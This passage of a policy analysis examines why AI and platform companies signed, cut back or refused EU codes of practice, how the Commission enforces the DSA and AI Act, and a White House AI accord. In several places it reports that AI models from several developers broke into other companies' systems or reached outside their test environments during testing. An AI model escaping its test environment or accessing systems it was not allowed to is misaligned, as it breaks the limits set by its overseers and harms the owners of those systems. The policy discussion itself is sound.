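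On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

If the proceedings go ahead, two companies that signed every chapter will be among the first to face them. This does not contradict the FAQ, because the Commission promised signatories trust but not immunity, and a model that breaks into other people's computers would raise questions about any developer. Google also disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Borak lists Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models had been involved in hacking incidents.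 Bloomberg mentions no plan to proceed against Google or Meta. The Commission may be questioning both companies privately, and the incidents may have differed in seriousness, but no public evidence so far suggests that refusing the code brought Meta closer scrutiny than OpenAI or Anthropic received.

The Commission may also have trouble showing that the Act applies. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Officials probably asked whether any victims were European because of that condition.

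Bloomberg's sources describe another route, which treats the break-ins as failures of risk assessment during internal research. KultureGeek notes that Article 55 covers risks connected with developing a model as well as selling it. On that reading, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic had properly assessed what their models might do during the tests, without having to prove that the Act regulates the tests themselves.

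### Early penalties or dialogue first

Just before enforcement began, researchers and campaign groups wrote to Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asking them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime's credibility depends on using penalties where appropriate. Soares (2026) spoke to Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years, and wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, without neglecting biological weapons or loss of control just because no visible accident had occurred.

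A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. There is a good case for this approach, because dialogue gave the Commission early word of the July incidents, before it had any power to demand that information. Questions are also quick to send, whereas a fine has to survive a court challenge. The Commission fined X two years after opening its case, and X is still contesting the fine.

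The Commission's experience also shows the limits of dialogue. Larger providers held back information in the spring, and in the autumn the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were not enough. Regnier says the rules have already made providers hand over information, but declined to give details, so outsiders can't judge how much dialogue achieved.

The campaigners have largely got the early start they wanted, since the first requests went out three weeks after the powers began. They have not yet seen a penalty, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil-society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement in late November. Proceedings in December or January would fall within Touzet's six months, but the timing would be politically awkward. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law in July,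 Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

The AI Office may be too small to do much more at once. It had 145 staff in July, the official told Soares, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. Benifei thinks that is far too few. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts to handle enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. US export controls have been another constraint. They delayed the EU's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model for months, The New Indian Express reports, although Anthropic had signed the code.

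## Why companies signed, cut back or refused

After four months of enforcement, companies still have little public evidence that refusing the AI model code brings closer scrutiny than signing it. They had even less when they made the choices in this table.

| Code | Company | Choice | Stated reason | Duty that still applied | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation code | X | Left in May 2023 | None | Assess and reduce systemic risks (DSA, Articles 34 and 35) from August 2023 | None for leaving; €120 million fine in 2025 for breaching other duties |
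| Disinformation code | Google | Dropped fact-checking and political advertising, January 2025 | Fact-checking not "relevant, pertinent and practicable"; ban on political ads | Articles 34 and 35 | None known |
| Disinformation code | Microsoft | Dropped over half its measures, January 2025 | Low risk on LinkedIn; Bing hosts no posts; terms too vague to audit | Articles 34 and 35, for Bing and LinkedIn | None known |
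| Disinformation code | TikTok | Dropped 37% of its measures, January 2025; kept most fact-checking on a condition | Ban on political ads | Articles 34 and 35 | None known |
| Disinformation code | Meta | Dropped about 15% for Facebook and Instagram, January 2025; kept most fact-checking under review | Overlapping measures; missing figures | Articles 34 and 35 | None known |
| AI model code | Meta | Refused, July 2025 | Legal uncertainty; measures beyond the Act | AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Must show alternative adequate means; no public report of a request |
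| AI model code | xAI | Signed the safety chapter only, July 2025 | Harm to innovation; over-reach on copyright | Articles 53 and 55 | Must show alternative adequate means under Article 53; no public report of a request |
| Labelling code | Meta | Signed the providers' section, July 2026 | People need tools to identify AI-generated media | AI Act, Article 50 | None known |
| Labelling code | X and xAI | Did not sign | None | Article 50 | Must justify their own measures |

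Companies with the same home country and the same legal duties made different choices, and Meta changed its position from one AI code to the next. Any explanation has to account for those differences as well as for the refusals. There are four plausible explanations: the codes have no influence on companies, the law behind the codes gives them influence, companies judge each clause by how much it would burden them, or companies choose for political reasons.

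### Codes that companies can leave for free

The bleakest view is that a company signs a code while membership brings good publicity and access to officials, then leaves or cuts back its commitments when they become a nuisance. Plenty in the record supports this view. No company in the table has paid a penalty that it would have avoided by signing. X's fine concerned duties that also apply to signatories. Google dropped its fact-checking commitments before removing its fact-check snippets, and the removal broke none of its remaining commitments.

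Some companies stayed in the disinformation code but promised very little. According to Democracy Reporting International, Microsoft Advertising dropped its commitments to give the code enough money and staff, to take part in a rapid response system, and to report its progress every year.

If a company can leave without penalty, it may also leave for reasons that have little to do with the code. *Twitter's retreat from the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Vander Maelen and Griffin, 2023) describes months of rumours about whether Twitter was willing or able to comply with EU rules after Musk had fired most of its legal and policy staff. A company that has lost the people who handle a code may leave it without much thought about free speech.

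Freedom to leave explains why companies could withdraw, but not why X gave up everything while Facebook kept 96 measures. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok also gave reasons row by row in their forms, and Meta and TikTok drafted conditions for fact-checking. That effort would have been wasted if they expected no regulator to care. Any signatory of the AI model code may withdraw at any time, yet no large developer has done so, including Google, which had openly complained about the text.

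WhatsApp and Messenger are hard to explain with almost any theory of these codes. Both signed a commitment on messaging apps, which includes design features that limit how far users can forward a message. Democracy Reporting International considers both services outside the DSA's scope in principle, so no DSA duty on systemic risk backed the commitment. In 2025 each dropped only three measures. The commitments may have been easy to keep because no DSA audit was coming, but Microsoft Advertising faced no such audit either and cut the largest share of all.

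### The law behind the code

Political scientists use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for a government's ability to legislate if private actors fail to regulate themselves. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Heritier and Eckert, 2008) is a study of environmental agreements by two industries at European level. The threat of legislation made the firms willing to regulate themselves. Once they had avoided legislation, the threat was weak while they carried out their agreements, and different market incentives explained why one industry performed better than the other.

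The firms in the 2008 study made promises to avoid a law, but the DSA and the AI Act were already law when companies decided whether to sign the EU codes, so signing could not prevent them. The closest equivalent to the earlier threat of legislation was the Commission's power to impose common rules if no adequate code for AI models appeared, and that threat faded once the code was ready. Any remaining pressure on a company had to come from enforcement of its existing duties.

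*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the classic account of how such pressure works. Ayres and Braithwaite start from the view that business executives want to make money, mostly want to obey the law, and care about their reputations. They argue that calculating firms take advantage of a regulator that relies on persuasion alone, but that a regulator that relies mostly on punishment loses the goodwill of responsible firms and spends its time in court.

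Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend tit-for-tat. The regulator cooperates until a firm cheats, punishes the firm, and forgives it when it complies again. This requires a graded set of sanctions, which they draw as a pyramid. From the bottom up, these are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, and finally suspension and loss of the firm's licence. Because firms know the regulator can use the harshest sanctions, it can mostly rely on the mildest. They call an agency with great powers that it hardly ever uses a "benign big gun".

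They add another pyramid for whole industries. It begins with self-regulation and rises to detailed state rules with automatic punishment, which gives an industry a reason to make self-regulation work. The Commission's fallback power over the AI model code worked at this industry level. It gave AI developers a shared interest in having some code, but gave no single developer a strong reason to sign it.

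The AI Act comes fairly close to the pyramid for single firms. The AI Office can move from informal talks to a simple request for information, a formal decision, an evaluation of the model, an order to correct it and a fine, and in extreme cases it can take the model off the market. It seems to be moving through these steps with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is doing so because their models broke into other people's computers, and none of the steps is a penalty for refusing to sign.

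Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a drastic sanction can be useless against a small offence, because the public would not accept its use and the firm knows that. The problem is worse for the Commission under the disinformation code, because dropping a measure is not an offence. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite Langbein and Kerwin, who showed that a rational firm may hold out even when compliance would be worth its cost, because bargaining postpones the expense and may reduce it. Penalties that rise with delay remove this advantage. X's advertising archive looks like an example of delay in the absence of such penalties. The Commission accepted a plan to repair it in July 2026, almost three years after the duty began.

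There is less evidence for the theory than its fame suggests. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990), Braithwaite reported on 96 Australian agencies, one group of which had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than the others, and Braithwaite called for fieldwork on how far a regulator can bluff.

If companies commit to codes because of the law, they would be expected to sign codes that restate a legal duty, drop promises that no law requires, and take more care as enforcement approaches. Several cases fit. X stayed in the hate-speech code, which deals with content that is already illegal, and the platforms made their deepest cuts to fact-checking, which no law required. Meta signed the labelling code just before Article 50 began to apply, and xAI rewrote its safety framework a month before the AI Office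 could impose fines.

In other cases, companies withdrew, cut back or refused as legal duties approached. X left the disinformation code three months before its DSA duties began. The other platforms shortened their lists of commitments because those commitments were about to gain legal weight. Meta refused the AI model code two weeks before the duties for AI models applied, and it still had not signed in September 2026, after the Commission had gained the power to fine it.

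There is a precedent for this in intermodal transport, where goods travel by more than one means, such as road and rail. Meyer found that the industry considered the Commission's threat of legislation very credible, yet self-regulation still did not produce the result that the theory predicts. A credible threat may therefore be necessary for self-regulation to work, but not enough by itself.

In April 2025, *Audit Cards* argued that AI developers would probably follow the code because they couldn't know which alternatives would satisfy the Act, so the code would in effect be binding until harmonised standards existed. The argument partly assumed that following the code gives a presumption of conformity, which it doesn't. The forecast still held for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta also cited legal uncertainty, but as a reason not to sign.

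### Opposite incentives for platforms and AI developers

The law behind a code can give companies a reason to sign or not to sign, depending on what a signature changes. Suppose a platform already labels posts that fact-checkers have rated false. If it signs up to the matching measure, an auditor checks the labels every year and may publish a negative opinion. If it drops the measure but keeps the labels, it can still describe them in its risk assessment, and the audit no longer covers them as a commitment. Dropping the measure is therefore safer, unless the platform values the goodwill that signing may earn.

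Signing the safety chapter is easier than refusing for an AI developer that already tests its models for skill at cyberattacks, because the tests become part of a method of compliance that the Commission has accepted. If the developer refuses, it has to run much the same tests and then argue that they are good enough.

The choice is harder for AI developers when a chapter includes measures they do not yet follow. A platform can decline individual measures, but a developer must accept or reject the whole chapter. It therefore has to weigh the burden of every unwelcome measure in the chapter against the work of proving compliance on its own and the risk that the AI Office will disagree. A developer may refuse a chapter because of one measure it finds intolerable, even if it could accept the rest.

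This explanation fits the general pattern better than any other so far. Platforms dropped measures while promising to continue the practices, as Meta did with its design against false stories, and most large Western developers signed the AI model code in full. The explanation fits the labelling code less well, because Amazon, Apple, TikTok and xAI stayed out even though signing that code also makes compliance easier to prove.

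Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that a regulator could let firms write their own rules in place of a default set, and could make the default unpleasant enough that every firm prefers to write its own. The AI Act's default is mildly unpleasant, because a developer that signs nothing must build its own case that it complies. The DSA's default is comfortable for a platform, which chooses its own measures against systemic risk and then defends them. On this reasoning, the Commission could make the disinformation code more attractive by putting heavier demands on platforms outside it, for example by requiring fuller evidence from those that drop a chapter.

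*When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of how platforms moderated content during an election, calls co-regulation under the DSA "a kind of enforced self-regulation". Ayres and Braithwaite used that phrase for a stricter system, in which each firm proposes its own rules, the agency approves them or sends them back, and a firm that breaks its rules breaks the law. A subscription document resembles the first step, but when Google submitted one without fact-checking, the Commission published it and had no procedure for rejecting it. A platform that breaks a promise in its document also does not thereby break the DSA. The safety chapter for AI models is closer to the original idea, since each developer writes its own framework and the AI Office checks it.

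*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that self-regulation is central to the AI Act's design and operation. Legislators added general-purpose AI late and left the duties vague, and formal standards would have taken too long, so they relied on a code that gives providers considerable discretion. The vague duties make the code's ready-made interpretation useful to a company that wants certainty, but they also give a company such as Meta more room to argue that the Act requires less.

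A developer's signature also gives its customers no legal protection. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that the Commission can count adherence to the code in a provider's favour, which may reduce a fine. But a business that builds a product on the model remains responsible for its own compliance, whether or not the provider signed. The code therefore creates less of the market pressure that Heritier and Eckert found important once the threat of legislation had receded.

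*Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a brief on the DSA by the think tank interface, compares codes across laws and describes the DSA's codes as formally voluntary but able to have legal consequences in practice. The text of the law supports this description, but by early December 2026 the Commission had announced no decision that counted a platform's shortened list of commitments against it.

### The price of particular clauses

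Companies may judge a code clause by clause, with their lawyers and product teams working out what each would require, then accept the easy ones and refuse the rest. The cuts of January 2025 seem to fit this pattern closely. Besides steep falls in promises on fact-checking, political advertising and support for researchers, Democracy Reporting International found falls of 38% in promises about where advertisements appear and 33% in those about empowering users. Promises to keep services free of manipulation fell by only 11%, and those about the code's own website by 12%. Platforms have their own reasons to remove fake accounts and spam, and a website costs them little.

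Ayres and Braithwaite write that some firms behave responsibly until the money at stake passes a certain level, and then act purely for profit. An audit makes a commitment more expensive, so a company could accept a clause in 2022 and refuse it in 2025 without any change in its principles.

A fair test of whether companies refused commitments because of the expense needs evidence of that expense from before they decided. Such evidence exists for fact-checking. Meta already had partners in almost every EU country, so the fact-checking chapter required little beyond what it was already doing, and it kept most of the measures. LinkedIn relied on one agency and would have had to expand greatly, and it kept none. TikTok, which had more partners than LinkedIn but fewer than Meta, kept slightly fewer measures than Meta, on a condition. YouTube, which had shown little sign of using fact-checks at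 all, also left the chapter.

xAI had published a draft safety framework before it signed the AI model code's safety chapter, but it had made no comparable promises to rightsholders. Meta rejected the AI Pact and the AI model code, which covers training data, but accepted a labelling code that does not.

LinkedIn's treatment of AI images suggests the same. In 2025 it declined a commitment to help users check where digital content came from, saying it would have to develop the technology itself. Democracy Reporting International points out that the text did not require this and named the C2PA standard, which others had already built, as a suitable tool. In 2026 LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, signed the providers' section of the labelling code, which requires signed metadata. By then Article 50 already required providers to mark AI output, so signing added less to Microsoft's obligations.

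Compliance costs are a weaker explanation when a company refuses a whole code. Meta could have signed only the transparency chapter, and X could have kept the measures on political advertising. Like Meta, OpenAI and Google train on enormous amounts of other people's work, yet both signed the copyright chapter. Meta's open releases might have made the safety chapter more expensive for it, but Mistral also publishes model weights and signed every chapter. Something besides compliance costs must have contributed to X's exit and Meta's refusal.

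Companies' decisions may depend partly on who makes them. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the same firm can respond differently to a regulator depending on which people the regulator deals with. Kaplan, Meta's global affairs chief, announced the refusal in 2025, and Reinisch, a vice-president for European policy, announced the signature in 2026. Meta has not described how it reached either decision, so the change of announcer may reflect only a division of labour.

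### Pressure from Washington

President Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, treats EU digital rules as an attack on American companies. A company that publicly refuses an entire code might therefore win favour with the US government. Threats of tariffs might also make the Commission slower to impose fines, which would make refusing less risky. If politics decided how companies responded, American companies should have turned against the codes together after Trump's return, and those most eager for good relations with the White House should have gone furthest.

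| Date | In Washington | Companies' choices around then |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Joe Biden is president | X leaves the disinformation code |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office | Meta signs its reduced form that day; Microsoft, Google and TikTok had signed theirs in the previous week |
| 21 February 2025 | A Trump memorandum promises tariffs in response to discriminatory foreign taxes, fines and other burdens on American firms | Meta and Google criticise the draft AI model code that month |
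| 25 August 2025 | Trump threatens substantial extra tariffs on countries with digital taxes, laws or rules that he considers discriminatory | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic have just signed the AI model code; Meta has refused and xAI has signed one chapter |
| July 2026 | Trump attacks the EU over its fine on Google | Google and Meta say they will sign the labelling code |

X left twenty months before Trump took office, so it cannot have been responding to his trade policy. The reductions of January 2025 are more plausibly a response to Trump, since companies had known since November 2024 that he would be president. Democracy Reporting International expected his administration to press for weaker digital rules, particularly in Europe, and rejected the claim that the platforms were cutting back to protect free speech. Politics doesn't explain the size of the cuts, however.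 In January 2025 Meta also announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, the change most likely to please Trump, yet it gave up the smallest share of its European commitments. Microsoft, which made no such gesture, gave up the most.

TikTok was in an unusual position because it had a Chinese parent company but, in January 2025, needed Trump's help against a law that threatened to ban it in the United States. It cut more than a third of its measures but kept most of its fact-checking. Either a political or a commercial motive could explain this.

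The summer of 2025 is a better test, because all the large American developers faced the same code under the same president within a few weeks. Five of them signed in full. Siemens, Airbus and other European companies also asked for relief from the AI Act in their letter, so hostility to the rules was not limited to American companies.

Events in July 2026 are even stronger evidence against a political explanation. The Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. This gave Google a strong excuse to stay out of a voluntary EU code, but both Google and Meta announced that month that they would sign one.

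American pressure may matter more to the Commission than to the companies. It has not stopped the Commission from fining X and Google, but it may partly explain why the disinformation part of X's case is still undecided. That part is also hard to prove, which could explain the delay equally well.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's name for AI), a voluntary agreement that covers some of the same topics as the safety chapter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Musk for xAI, which SpaceX owns.

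The companies agreed to have four layers of checks on their most advanced models:

- internal controls on the models' capabilities and behaviour, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that tests whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a board committee that receives reports from all of them.

Trump's AI accord creates no legal duties. He called it "morally" binding and said the industry would police itself, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, which says the document gives few details. In the EU, the same companies face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

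Meta signed the accord even though it provides for outside evaluation, one of the features of the EU's AI model code that critics attacked most. Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether the company's own controls work as intended, whereas under the EU code outsiders test the model itself and may publish what they find. The EU code also requires a report to a regulator. A company that weighs clauses by the burden they impose would find the accord much easier to accept.

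The accord is also some of the best evidence for the political explanation. Meta and xAI, the two American developers that had refused all or most of the EU code, signed the accord at once when the White House asked. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the code and the accord. But Microsoft and Amazon did not simply follow Washington. Both companies had signed the whole EU code. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the accord event and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

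The accord was also made under a weak threat of legislation, or "shadow of hierarchy". Its text leaves open turning the measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also recently disclosed that their models had reached outside test environments, which gave all three a reason to promise something before legislators acted. In the pattern Heritier and Eckert describe, such a threat is enough to produce promises, but it is less clear who makes companies keep them once the threat has passed.

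The Biden administration obtained similar promises from AI companies in 2023 and later secured others on AI-generated sexual images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines the 2023 promises and calls the AI Act "a clear counter example" to the voluntary approach of several governments. The contrast is not complete, because the AI Act relies on a voluntary code to spell out its duties. But Meta still owes the AI Office an explanation after rejecting the code, whereas a company can leave the accord without further obligation.

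Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies in the accord had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Meta has to show the AI Office by alternative adequate means that it manages systemic risk, and it could submit its auditor's report as evidence. If the office accepted the report, Meta would have met part of its European duty through a promise to Trump. If the office rejected it as too thin, companies would learn how much proof it expects from a developer that refuses its code, which they still don't know.
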